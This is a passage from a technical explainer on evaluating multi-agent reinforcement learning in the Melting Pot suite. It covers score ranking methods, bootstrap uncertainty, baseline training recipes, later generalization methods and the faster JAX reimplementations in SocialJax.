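The interquartile mean has a similar blind spot. If a population collapses in a fifth of the scenarios, those results all fall in the quarter that the formula drops, so it makes no difference whether the agents did slightly badly there or lost everything. For a test of how agents treat strangers, these may be the most important results. Agarwal and colleagues suggest publishing a performance profile as well, which gives the share of scores above each threshold τ:

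F(τ) = (number of scores above τ) / (number of scores).

A profile that starts at 0.8 for τ = 0 means that a fifth of the scores are no better than the low reference. The 2023 Melting Pot contest used an interquartile mean only to check its ranking.

### Ranking agents without averaging

Some methods replace the average. Three scenarios from the 2021 table are far too few for a real ranking, but they are enough to show how the methods' results differ. The entries are min-max scores, calculated across all the agents that Leibo and colleagues tested.

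| Scenario | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 0 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed, 2 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Clean Up, 5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| **Mean** | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| **Median** | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

By the mean, V-MPO is best and A3C worst. By the median, the order is exactly the other way round.

**Elo.** The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, gives each player a rating r. It predicts that player i beats player j with probability

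p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

After each match, player i's rating changes by η(S − p), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the predicted probability that i wins, and η is typically 16 or 32. With η = 16, the winner of an even match gains 8 points and the loser drops 8.

The populations in a Melting Pot comparison never face each other, so a "win" has to mean a higher score in the same scenario. In the table, A3C beats OPRE in two of three scenarios, OPRE beats V-MPO in two of three, and V-MPO beats A3C in two of three. Each algorithm wins three of its six comparisons, so Elo gives them equal ratings and predicts even odds for every pair.

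Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found such a cycle among real Go programs in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

Near-copies of an agent also distort Elo. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo puts A's chance of beating C at only 63%. Researchers create this kind of pool when they enter one algorithm in a comparison under several settings.

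Leibo and colleagues reported Elo ratings in 2021, rating competitive substrates separately from the rest. They then rescaled the ratings so that the lowest agent got 0 and the highest got 1, which again makes the scale depend on the set of agents.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose **Nash averaging**, which rates agents using a game between two imaginary players. One player weights the agents to maximize the expected score, and the other weights the tasks to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by changing only its own weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. An agent's rating is its average score under the equilibrium task weights.

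For the three scenarios in the table, the equilibrium puts all the weight on Clean Up, where the best score, OPRE's 0.40, is lower than the best score in either of the other two. OPRE therefore comes first, ahead of V-MPO with 0.17 and A3C with 0.05.

Duplicate tasks do not affect Nash averaging. Adding a second copy of the Clean Up scenario to the table would change the mean scores to 0.429 for OPRE and 0.427 for V-MPO, putting OPRE in the lead, but the Nash averages would stay the same. This is useful for a suite with several variants of the same test, such as the two Clean Up scenarios whose bots both wait for two cleaners.

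However, the method can ignore most of the evidence. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents on 54 Atari games, it put all the weight on four games, and four agents tied for first place. Adding a random agent and human players moved the weight to a different set of four games, with only one game in common, and changed which agents tied. Small changes in the scores can also make the weights jump. The method needs normalized scores as well, so it has the same problems with references. In Melting Pot, a scenario where every algorithm scores 0 against fixed references would get all the weight, and all the algorithms would tie.

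Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that their method does not let users choose the weights, so someone who cares more about public goods than about paintball cannot express that preference. Later work has extended the method to games with more players and mixed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that an earlier extension loses the guarantee that copies have no effect, and offers a rating method that restores it.

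Lanctot and colleagues treat every task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. Only the order within a task matters, so the method needs no reference agents and no normalization to make returns from different tasks comparable.

Borda gives points for each place on a ballot, plurality counts only first places, and Copeland counts the pairwise contests each agent wins. An agent that beats every other in these contests is the Condorcet winner. Copeland always ranks it first, but Borda and plurality may not. The table has no Condorcet winner because of the cycle. A rule called maximal lotteries handles this by giving each algorithm a probability, here one third, which makes the lack of a winner explicit.

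Lanctot and colleagues tried nine voting rules on the Atari results. All of them ranked Rainbow first, and the rankings differed only in where they placed A3C, which ranged from second under plurality to fifth under Borda and Copeland. When they added the random agent and the human players, the order of the original eight hardly changed, unlike under Nash averaging. They also tested the rules as predictors on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. Copeland's rule predicted the final standings of held-out games best and was significantly better than Elo, while Borda was significantly worse.

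Voting ignores how much one agent beats another by. A3C's lead over V-MPO is 9.6 points in scenario 0 of the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.4 points in scenario 2, but each counts as one vote. A lead as small as the one in Running with Scissors may be noise, but it still counts as a vote unless the researcher declares a tie. Voting also counts duplicate tasks separately, so the seven kitchens would count as seven votes. Lanctot and colleagues consider this an advantage, since evaluators may want to give some tasks more weight.

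The choice of voting rule usually affects the middle of a ranking most. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that different rules reshuffled the middle ranks of the entries to the 2024 Concordia contest but left the top and bottom fairly stable.

Despite its flaws, Elo holds up well in practice. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues simulated a setting where evaluation is resource-intensive. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. The error is the distance between that ranking and the correct one, and Elo reduced it reliably. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) describes a newer method that also gives each agent a rating, but fits the ratings so that the final order disagrees as little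 as possible with the ballots. It matched Elo on artificial data and did significantly better on real Atari results.

None of these methods is clearly right for Melting Pot. For a small set of scenarios, a table of scores with no overall ranking is the least misleading summary. Anyone who needs a ranking can compute one from mean scores with fixed references and another with a voting rule, then treat agents whose order differs between the two as tied.

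### Runs, episodes and intervals

Two kinds of chance affect a score. Episodes differ because the evaluator draws new players and the game has random events, and running more test episodes averages this out. Training runs differ because the same algorithm can produce a cooperative population in one run and an uncooperative one in the next. Averaging this out takes more training runs, because even a thousand episodes with one population are weak evidence about the algorithm that produced it.

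Agapiou and colleagues trained three populations per algorithm on each substrate. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games to find out how unreliable small numbers of runs can be. They found that median scores needed roughly 50 to 100 runs for the uncertainty to become small, and that some published comparisons may have had the wrong winner. The interquartile mean needed fewer runs. Few laboratories could do 50 runs on Melting Pot, so the practical alternative is to publish how uncertain the result is.

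Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap, which for Melting Pot could work like this:

1. For each substrate, draw three runs at random from the three available. The same run can come up more than once.
2. Compute the summary score, such as the interquartile mean, from the runs drawn.
3. Repeat this many times. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), which also had three runs per game, used 50,000 repetitions.
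4. Sort the results and take the values at 2.5% and 97.5% as the ends of a 95% interval.

"Stratified" means drawing separately for each substrate, so that every substrate keeps its weight. All the scenario scores from one run should be drawn together, because they come from the same population. An unusually aggressive population may do badly in every scenario, so treating the scenarios as independent would make the interval too narrow.

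With three runs, even a correctly computed bootstrap interval is too narrow, because it can only resample those three results. Agarwal and colleagues found that such 95% intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time. An interval from three runs is still better than none, but two algorithms whose intervals are barely separated may not really differ.

### What to publish

A table of raw focal per-capita returns, with one row for each scenario and training run, is the most useful thing to publish. Leibo and colleagues printed average returns for every scenario in 2021, so anyone can recompute their scores with other reference values or test a different ranking method, which a chart of normalized scores would not allow.

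A paper that scales scores between a random agent and an exploiter should report both agents' returns in every scenario, name the algorithm that trained the exploiter, and mark the scenarios where either agent failed. If it uses the best and worst tested agents instead, it should name them. It should also give the version of the suite, because the same scenario number can refer to different bots in different versions.

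Researchers should report the number of training runs separately from the number of test episodes per scenario, give an interval for each summary score, and state which version of the trained agents they tested. Agarwal and colleagues found that some Atari papers reported the best score from any point in training while others reported the final score, and that the gap between the two conventions was larger than the real difference between the algorithms. Picking the training checkpoint with the best scenario score against Melting Pot's public bots would also amount to tuning on the test.

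Agapiou and colleagues released standard evaluation scripts with Melting Pot 2.0 so that papers would report results in the same format. They hope this will let researchers pool results from many papers, as medical researchers do in meta-analyses.

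## Training agents and reading the baseline results

Researchers who test a new method on Melting Pot usually compare it with the baseline agents that came with the suite. Leibo and colleagues trained the first baselines in 2021, and Agapiou and colleagues trained new ones for version 2.0 in 2022. The best algorithm in 2021 was not the best in 2022, and in several games the agents with the highest training scores did badly with unfamiliar co-players.

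### The recipe

For version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues trained every algorithm three times on each substrate. Each agent learns for a billion steps, or roughly a million episodes. A run usually produces as many agents as the game has players, so a run on Clean Up produces seven. In Coins and most of the two-player matrix games, a run produces five agents that take turns as partners. In 2021 each substrate had only one run, and the two agents in a two-player game trained only with each other.

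All the algorithms use the same small neural network, which processes each image as follows:

1. Two convolutional layers look for local patterns. The first reads the image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the exact size of one map square, and the second combines neighbouring squares.
2. Two ordinary layers of 64 units each compress the result.
3. A recurrent layer called an LSTM, with 128 units, combines this with a memory of earlier steps.
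4. One output gives the probability of each action, and another estimates the reward still to come.

These layer sizes imply only a few hundred thousand adjustable weights.

The training settings also make the agents short-sighted. In training, a reward t steps away counts 0.99^t as much as an immediate one, which is 37% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. The test score counts all rewards equally. An agent that provokes a grim reciprocator loses reward for the rest of the episode, but most of this loss hardly counts in training. Training also cuts each episode into sequences of 100 steps, so it cannot directly teach the network to remember something for longer than that.

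ACB (actor-critic baseline) is the algorithm that Leibo and colleagues called A3C. It is a plain actor-critic method with an extra training task of telling nearby moments apart. This task encourages the LSTM to store useful information.

V-MPO also has an actor and a critic. At each update it builds a target policy that gives more weight to the actions that did better than the critic estimated. It then moves the actual policy towards this target, with a limit on how far it can move at once.

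OPRE, short for "options as responses", mixes 16 sub-policies called options, each of which can become a response to a different kind of behaviour by the other players. During training, the critic receives the co-players' observations and learns which option suits the situation. The actor learns to choose the same option from its own observations.

The prosocial variants replace each agent's reward at every step with the average reward of all N players, (r₁ + … + r_N)/N. Leibo and colleagues trained prosocial variants of all three algorithms, but version 2.0 includes them only for ACB and OPRE.

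A replication of version 2.0 also needs these settings:

| | ACB | V-MPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Sequences per update | 256 | 256 | 96 |

Agapiou and colleagues saved copies of each population throughout training and tested every copy in all of the substrate's scenarios. They published the learning curves with the standard deviation over the three runs, so researchers can compare a replication with the whole curve, not just the final scores.

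### A ranking that reversed

In 2021 V-MPO had the best average score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. In version 2.0 A3C, listed as ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE.

Agapiou and colleagues' main hypothesis is that ACB benefited from PopArt, which rescales the critic's estimates. Without rescaling, the same settings have to work for games with very different rewards. In King of the Hill, a team earns 1 for every step that it holds the hill, so the discounted reward still to come can reach 100. In the 2021 Running with Scissors, it rarely exceeds 1. A learning rate that suits one game may be far too high or too low for the other.

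PopArt keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of the returns G that the critic has to predict, and trains the critic to predict (G − μ)/σ. If μ is 20 and σ is 10, an output of 1.5 stands for an estimate of 35. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the critic's last layer so that its estimates stay the same. If that layer computes wx + b, its new weights are

w′ = wσ/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

If μ rises to 25 and σ to 20, the output changes from 1.5 to 0.5 and still represents 35. PopArt also rescales the signal that trains the actor.

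V-MPO already had PopArt in 2021, while A3C and OPRE did not. If the hypothesis is right, V-MPO's lead over A3C in 2021 was partly a lead for PopArt. But Agapiou and colleagues changed several other things at the same time:

| | 2021 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| PopArt | V-MPO only | All three algorithms |
| Settings | Taken from the original publications | Tuned on a few substrates |
| V-MPO's learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
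| How OPRE's critic combines what co-players see | Keeps each player's information separate | Averages it |
| Training runs per substrate | 1 | 3 |
| Scenarios | About 85 | More than 250, all new |

Any of these could have affected the order. For example, OPRE's critic now averages over the other players, so one aggressive neighbour in a sixteen-player game contributes only a fifteenth of the average. Agapiou and colleagues expect this to limit OPRE in large games, and also suggest the new scenarios may be harder for it.

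A ranking of this kind compares particular implementations and gives little evidence about the ideas behind them. Someone who claims that a new method beats ACB should give both the same network, rescaling and amount of tuning. A better experiment runs the same program with and without the new idea and changes nothing else.

### When cooperation in training does not last

Training scores can be misleading too. Stag Hunt is the clearest example. Hunting stag pays 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 2. These are the raw returns of OPRE agents in the 2021 experiments:

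| Stag Hunt test | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 |
| One focal player among seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| One focal player among seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Two focal players among six grim reciprocators | 40.4 | 27.7 | 4.0 |

Group reward makes it easier for a population to settle on stag. Let p be the chance that the partner hunts stag. An agent trained only on its own reward expects 4p from stag and 2 from hare, so it prefers stag when p is above 1/2. An agent trained on group reward counts both players' payoffs, so it expects 8p + 2(1 − p) from stag and 2p + 4(1 − p) from hare, and prefers stag when p is above 1/4.

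The prosocial agents nevertheless earned almost nothing among hare hunters, because they had met only cooperators in training. Their prosocial goal should have led them to switch from stag to hare when paired with a hare hunter, since switching raises the pair's total from 2 to 4.

This explanation doesn't cover the third row. Stag is the best choice among stag hunters, yet the prosocial agents earned less than half as much as the others. They may have taken part in fewer encounters, because an agent trained on group reward also earns from encounters between other players and has less reason to seek out its own. Researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem. Prosocial OPRE had a similar weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator should do well among grim reciprocators, which retaliate after one defection, but prosocial OPRE earned 7.9 among them, while ordinary OPRE earned 30.5.

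In Clean Up, agents learned to earn reward only when they trained on group reward. All three algorithms earned 0.0 in self-play when each agent trained on its own reward. The prosocial versions, which trained on group reward, earned 36.9 with A3C, 72.8 with OPRE and 188.6 with V-MPO. An agent that cleans the river alone gets nothing for it unless apples grow and it gets back to the orchard before the others have eaten them. If nobody cleans, no apples grow, and the agents have no reward to learn from. Under group reward, a cleaner receives a seventh of the value of every apple that anyone picks, even while it is at the river.

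In Commons Harvest: Open, the advantage of group reward can disappear as unfamiliar players join. The table gives V-MPO's returns in the 2021 version, which had sixteen players. The bots in these scenarios tend to zap, and they overharvest.

| Commons Harvest: Open test | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| 14 focal players, 2 bots | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
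| 10 focal players, 6 bots | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |

In self-play, agents trained for a billion steps on their own reward earned about half as much as agents that moved at random. The trained agents had learned to pick apples quickly, so they stripped the patches, while random agents pick too slowly to do this. The prosocial agents earned four times as much as the selfish ones in self-play, 1.5 times as much with two bots, and less with six.

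Averaged over the whole suite, prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones in both releases, partly because group reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped. But in version 2.0, prosocial agents had the best test scores in Stag Hunt, the game that had shown their weakness most clearly in 2021, as well as in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two of the Commons Harvest maps. The scenarios were new, so this change may not mean that agents had become any better at dealing with strangers.

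In the 2021 results, background players also earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, except in the Chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned to play well. Melting Pot's main score does not count this benefit. Both reports conclude that agents need to balance self-interest and cooperation according to the situation, which none of the baselines learned to do reliably.

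### Games where nothing generalized

In version 2.0, all the tested algorithms scored close to random play on Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Paintball: Capture the Flag.

The cooking failure began in training, at least in 2021, when no agent earned more in self-play than a random one. In the competitive games, self-play scores can't be used to detect a problem, because the average return is always 0, whether a team is expert or has learned nothing. In one 2021 Capture the Flag scenario, the tested teams earned between −12.8 and −12.3 against unfamiliar opponents, while exploiters earned −1.8.

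The baselines missed some simple opportunities. In the eight-player Running with Scissors of 2021, one scenario had four bots that always collected rock. The focal players only had to collect paper and approach the bots. An exploiter earned 0.60 this way, while the best baseline, V-MPO, earned 0.06.

Agapiou and colleagues warn against treating their results as definitive for any algorithm, because they did not tune each one carefully or try to reach the state of the art. They describe the scores as a reasonable rough estimate for off-the-shelf methods and encourage researchers to run their own baselines. Beating the published scores is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better, especially if that method had months of tuning.

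### Later methods that faced held-out bots

Most later methods tested on scenarios try to give agents a wider range of training partners. *RPM* (2022) stores earlier versions of the agents, ranked by how well they performed, and loads them as partners, so an agent meets beginners and experts instead of only the current versions of its partners. *RPM* trained agents on six substrates for 200 million frames, with three runs for its method and four for the baselines. It tested them on only one scenario per substrate, which is too few to show whether they can handle both generous and hostile strangers.

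Old versions of an agent still come from its own training history. If a population always played dove in Chicken, no stored version will be a determined hawk. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Distillation*, address this with training partners that deliberately depart from the population's habits. In each round, their method, BiDist, randomly chooses some players to learn and lets a second set of networks control the rest. These stand-in networks alternate between two phases:

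- In the forward phase, they learn to imitate the learning agents. Because they update only at intervals, they lag behind and preserve some of the older behaviour.
- In the reverse phase, they learn to behave differently from the learning agents.

The difference between a learner's policy π and a stand-in's policy π̃ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ π(a | o) · log(π(a | o) / π̃(a | o)), summed over the actions a for observation o.

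Suppose that a learner plays dove 90% of the time and hawk 10%. A stand-in that plays each 50% of the time has D = 0.37, and one that plays hawk 90% of the time has D = 1.76. Increasing D therefore moves the stand-in towards the opposite preference, whereas making it more random would only bring it to an even mix. The reverse phase uses a learning rate 100 times lower than the forward phase, because increasing D too aggressively produces partners that play nonsensically.

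Feng and colleagues tested BiDist on the first five scenarios of each of five substrates from version 2.0: Pure Coordination, Coop Mining, Chicken, Coins and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. BiDist had the best score in 22 of the 25 scenarios and came within 0.04 of the best in the other three. When they left out the reverse phase in Pure Coordination, performance fell to about the level of the ranked memory of old policies.

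These scores are min-max normalized among the six compared methods, with no exploiter, so a score of 1.00 means only that BiDist did best of the six. RandNet, which adds a random layer to the network to make a single agent more robust, came last in 23 of the 25 scenarios, so a score of 0.5 usually means halfway between RandNet and BiDist. In two of the Coins scenarios, the plain baseline MAPPO, a common multi-agent version of PPO, scored 0.97, about the same as BiDist.

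*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes a different approach and changes how agents learn to treat one another. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic estimated. The method adds a push to the learning of each action at time t:

push = (γA₁ + γ²A₂ + γ³A₃ + …) · B,

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the agent's own advantages one, two and more steps earlier, γ is the discount, and B is the other player's advantage now. A positive push makes the action more likely.

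Suppose the sum in brackets is +2 because the agent has been doing well. An action that gives the other player an advantage of B = +1 then gets a push of +2. If the sum is −2, the same helpful action gets a push of −2, and a harmful one with B = −1 gets +2. Agents therefore learn to help the other player after doing well and to retaliate after doing badly. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents behaved much like tit-for-tat.

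The experimenters tested the method on the two held-out scenarios of the seven-player Commons Harvest: Open in Melting Pot 2.0. They report scores of 1.78 and 1.48, an average of 1.63, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploiter scores 1. The best competing method averaged 0.94. In recorded episodes, more apple patches survived for longer than with agents trained by PPO.

The size of this lead is uncertain for several reasons. The score comes from the best of ten training runs, evaluated 100 times, while the published Melting Pot baselines are averages of three runs. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The method also uses a transformer, while the baselines use a small LSTM. The exploiter should score exactly 1 because it defines the scale, but the published results list it at 0.91 and 0.76.

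The 1.63 and BiDist's 1.00 are on different scales, so they cannot be compared. Both results are good evidence that a new training method can beat standard ones in particular games, but they cover 2 and 25 scenarios respectively, out of more than 250.

Other tests also use only some of Melting Pot's substrates. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on six, including Clean Up and Stag Hunt, then tests them in scenarios. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* reports that its method had the highest mean performance across two other games and one Melting Pot substrate. The 2023 contest tested its entries more broadly, and *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses 26 of them on 51 scenarios.

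### Papers that skip the held-out test

Some papers use Melting Pot's games without its scenarios. In *CoDreamer*, Toledo and Prorok (2024) state that they trained and evaluated agents only on the original games because they were interested in cooperation rather than generalization to unfamiliar co-players.

Toledo and Prorok's CoDreamer gives each agent a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next, so that the agent can practise in imagined episodes. Nearby agents also exchange messages to improve these predictions and to choose actions. Toledo and Prorok tested the method on Daycare, Coop Mining and two of the cooking maps, with only 500,000 steps of training. CoDreamer beat a version without messages, and both beat independent PPO, which never scored above 0.1 on a normalized scale.

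The experiment supports the claim that messages help agents learn from little data. It doesn't show how well independent PPO would do with the standard budget, which is 2,000 times larger. The experiment also gave every agent the sum of all players' rewards, which removes the conflict between players in Coop Mining. Melting Pot's bots cannot send or receive these messages, so an agent playing only with them would lose the method's main advantage.

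*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* trained agents with different personas on Clean Up, Commons Harvest: Open and the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, then tested whether an agent's behaviour could be matched to its persona and how much the personas' policies differed. It held back two of the twelve personas for testing, but these were descriptions for the agents to act out, not unfamiliar co-players.

Skipping the scenarios is reasonable for questions like these, but the scores are then not Melting Pot results in the usual sense. A paper that reported only self-play on the 2021 Commons Harvest: Open would have found a fourfold gain from group reward, but the effect reversed when agents played with six unfamiliar co-players.

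The computation required is rarely a good reason to skip the test. The bots already exist, and testing involves no learning. Running 100 episodes in each of Clean Up's nine scenarios takes roughly a million steps, about 0.1% of the number normally used to train a single agent.

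## Running the games faster: JAX suites for social dilemmas

The most compute-intensive part of a Melting Pot experiment is training the agents for a billion steps. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *SocialJax* that this takes over 1,000 processors or a very long wait. They and several other groups have rewritten such games so that thousands of copies run at once on a single graphics card. This makes training tens to hundreds of times faster, but most of the new suites for social dilemmas don't include held-out co-players.

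### Where the time goes

Usually, the computer's main processor runs the game, while a graphics card, which can do thousands of simple calculations at once, runs and trains the neural networks. At every step, the processor works out what each player sees and copies it to the card's memory. The card computes the actions, and the computer copies them back so the processor can advance the game. Each chip spends part of its time waiting for the other. A processor with 14 cores can also run only about 14 games at once at full speed, far too few to make full use of a modern card.

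Guo and colleagues measured the speed of Clean Up with players that act at random, on a machine with 14 processor cores and one Nvidia A100 graphics card. One copy of the Melting Pot 2.0 game ran at 2,700 steps per second. Their own version ran at 610,000 steps per second in total, spread over 4,096 copies on the card. At these speeds, a billion steps take

- 1,000,000,000 / 2,700 = 370,000 seconds, or about 103 hours, in the original
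- 1,000,000,000 / 610,000 = 1,640 seconds, or about 27 minutes, in the new version.

The original would do better with one copy on each core, but even 14 perfectly parallel copies would need over seven hours.

### Writing a game for a graphics card

JAX is Google's Python library for fast numerical computing. A game written in JAX consists mainly of one function that advances it by a step:

(new state, observations, rewards) = step(state, actions, random key).

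The function has to be pure, meaning its output depends only on its inputs and it changes nothing else. Randomness also has to be passed in, as the random key, because an ordinary random number generator keeps its own hidden state.

The first time the program calls this function, JAX compiles it into machine code for the card. JAX's vmap operation then turns a function for one game into a function for many. If one map is an array of 20 by 30 numbers, 4,096 maps form an array of 4,096 by 20 by 30, and the card applies the same instructions to all of them in parallel. The neural networks are on the same card, so no data needs to move between chips.

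Compilation happens before the program knows any of the values in the game, so the code cannot use an ordinary Python "if" to decide what to do next. It has to calculate every possible outcome and then select one. In Commons Harvest, for example, where an apple's chance of growing back depends on the apples around it, one step of regrowth could work like this:

1. Count the apples within two squares of every cell. Call the count n.
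2. Look up each cell's chance of regrowth, p, in the list (0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.025), at position min(n, 3), counting from zero.
3. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for every cell.
4. Place an apple in each cell that is an empty tree and has u < p. Leave the other cells alone.

The card does this arithmetic even for walls. The waste is small here, but it grows in games with many rare events, because the card has to compute every event in every copy at every step.

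Arrays must also keep the same size throughout. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), a library of multi-agent games and algorithms, therefore fixes the number of agents at the start of an episode, and agents that drop out early keep sending dummy actions. Rutherford and colleagues add that the approach works poorly with very large observations. Melting Pot's images would be a problem because seven players in each of 4,096 copies of a game would together receive about 670 million numbers at every step.

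The gain comes entirely from running many copies. A single copy of Clean Up in JAX runs at 1,100 steps per second, less than half the speed of the original.

Researchers can do whole training runs in parallel in the same way. Rutherford and colleagues trained 1,024 separate populations on a simple game of moving particles in 198 seconds, while an older library took 70 minutes to train one. This speed would make it practical to train each algorithm more than the three times used for the 2022 baselines. Larger games use more of the card's memory, so fewer runs fit at once.

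### The nine games of SocialJax

Guo, Joel Leibo and colleagues adapted nine Melting Pot substrates. Leibo, of Google DeepMind, was the lead author of the first Melting Pot paper. The table gives steps per second with random actions.

| Game | Players | Melting Pot 2.0, one copy | SocialJax, 4,096 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 12,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, Closed, Partnership | 7 | 3,700 | 790,000 |
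| Clean Up | 7 | 2,700 | 610,000 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | 3,600 | 1,500,000 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 4,200 | 980,000 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 4,100 | 1,200,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 5 | 4,500 | 2,700,000 |

Training is much slower than these speeds suggest because the networks also have to act and learn. A billion steps of Coins would take about five minutes at 3.4 million steps per second, but training for a billion steps takes up to three hours. The published settings for training on Clean Up also use only 256 copies of the game. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports a similar training speed for a JAX version of a survival game. Four agents trained for 250 million steps in 57 minutes on one Nvidia L40S card, or 3.8 hours per billion steps.

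Guo and colleagues estimate that the same billion steps of Coins in Melting Pot would take about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 hours with Stable-Baselines3, the two public libraries for which Melting Pot has open-source training code. They extrapolated these times from the measured speed without completing the runs. For Clean Up, they report a speed-up of 50 to 140 times. DeepMind has not released the code for its own baselines, so outsiders can't compare SocialJax with it.

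### Between selfish and shared reward

The main algorithm in SocialJax is independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent learns from its own observations with PPO, a standard actor-critic method. Guo and colleagues trained it on each agent's own reward and on a common reward for the group. They also tried mixtures of the two, a method called reward exchange. Agent i keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the n − 1 others, so it learns from

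Uᵢ = s · rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ, summed over every other player j.

The exchange ratio is the weight on another player's reward divided by s, the weight on one's own. It is 0 for purely selfish agents and 1 for a common reward. With seven players and a ratio of 0.5, s is 1/4, so an agent gets 0.25 for each apple it eats and 0.125 for each apple another player eats.

| Mean return | Own reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward |
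|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, agents with a ratio of 0.5 earned almost twice as much as agents with a common reward, but the return varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 340. Guo and colleagues suggest that some self-interest helps agents learn which of their own actions led to reward. In Coop Mining, a little sharing is enough, while in Gift Refinement any step away from the common reward greatly reduces the return.

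Another method, social value orientation, gives an agent a target for how reward should be divided. The game's division at any moment is the angle

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

which is 45° when the agent earns as much as the others do on average. The agent loses w · |target − θ| from its reward, where w sets how much it cares. Guo and colleagues got the highest returns with a target of 90°, which asks for everything to go to the others. Even so, these agents earned only 255 in Commons Harvest: Open, against 420 for IPPO with a common reward. They left apples on the trees for one another, and too many apples stayed there.

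Guo and colleagues also implemented two methods that use group information during training. MAPPO has a critic that receives every agent's observations. It did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms but worse than IPPO with a common reward in Gift Refinement and Commons Harvest: Partnership. VDN learns a single team value as the sum of individual values, and it did poorly in the harder games.

All these scores come from agents playing with their training partners. In the main IPPO experiments, a single network controls every player, as in Melting Pot's universalization test, except that here the agents train that way.

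### Checking that a game is a dilemma

A small change to a map or a growth rate can remove the conflict that makes a game interesting. If apples grew fast enough in a dirty river, for instance, nobody would need to clean it. Guo and colleagues checked their versions with Schelling diagrams, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Let C(k) be the return of an agent that cooperates while k of its co-players cooperate, and D(k) the return of an agent that defects in the same company. A game with N players is a social dilemma if

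1. C(N − 1) > D(0), so that everyone prefers general cooperation to general defection
2. C(N − 1) > C(0), so that cooperating with cooperators beats cooperating alone
3. D(k) > C(k) for small k, for large k, or for both.

Researchers call the temptation to defect among defectors fear, and the temptation to defect among cooperators greed. Both are present in a prisoner's dilemma where D(0) = 1 exceeds C(0) = 0 and D(1) = 5 exceeds C(1) = 3. Only fear is present in a Stag Hunt where D(0) = 2 exceeds C(0) = 0 but D(1) = 2 is less than C(1) = 4.

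To draw the diagrams, Guo and colleagues took cooperators from the populations trained on a common reward and defectors from those trained on their own reward. They mixed the two in different numbers and averaged the returns over 30 episodes. They found fear in Coins, Mushrooms, Gift Refinement and the three Commons Harvest games, and mainly greed in Clean Up, Coop Mining and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Clean Up, apples grew only with at least three cooperators. In Commons Harvest: Open, a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns. On the Closed map, it took more than one defector to do this, because a defector that has emptied one room must find its way into the other.

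The diagrams depend on the trained policies as well as the rules. By the rules of Coins, a player beside a partner who never retaliates gains 1 for each coin it steals and loses nothing, so greed should be present too. But Guo and colleagues report that cooperating earns more reward there. Repeating the check with hand-written policies would be worthwhile. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) offers another way to check. Before studying people in five-player Clean Up on a map of 23 by 16 squares, the experimenters compared the rewards for cleaning and eating with those for eating alone.

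### Other fast suites

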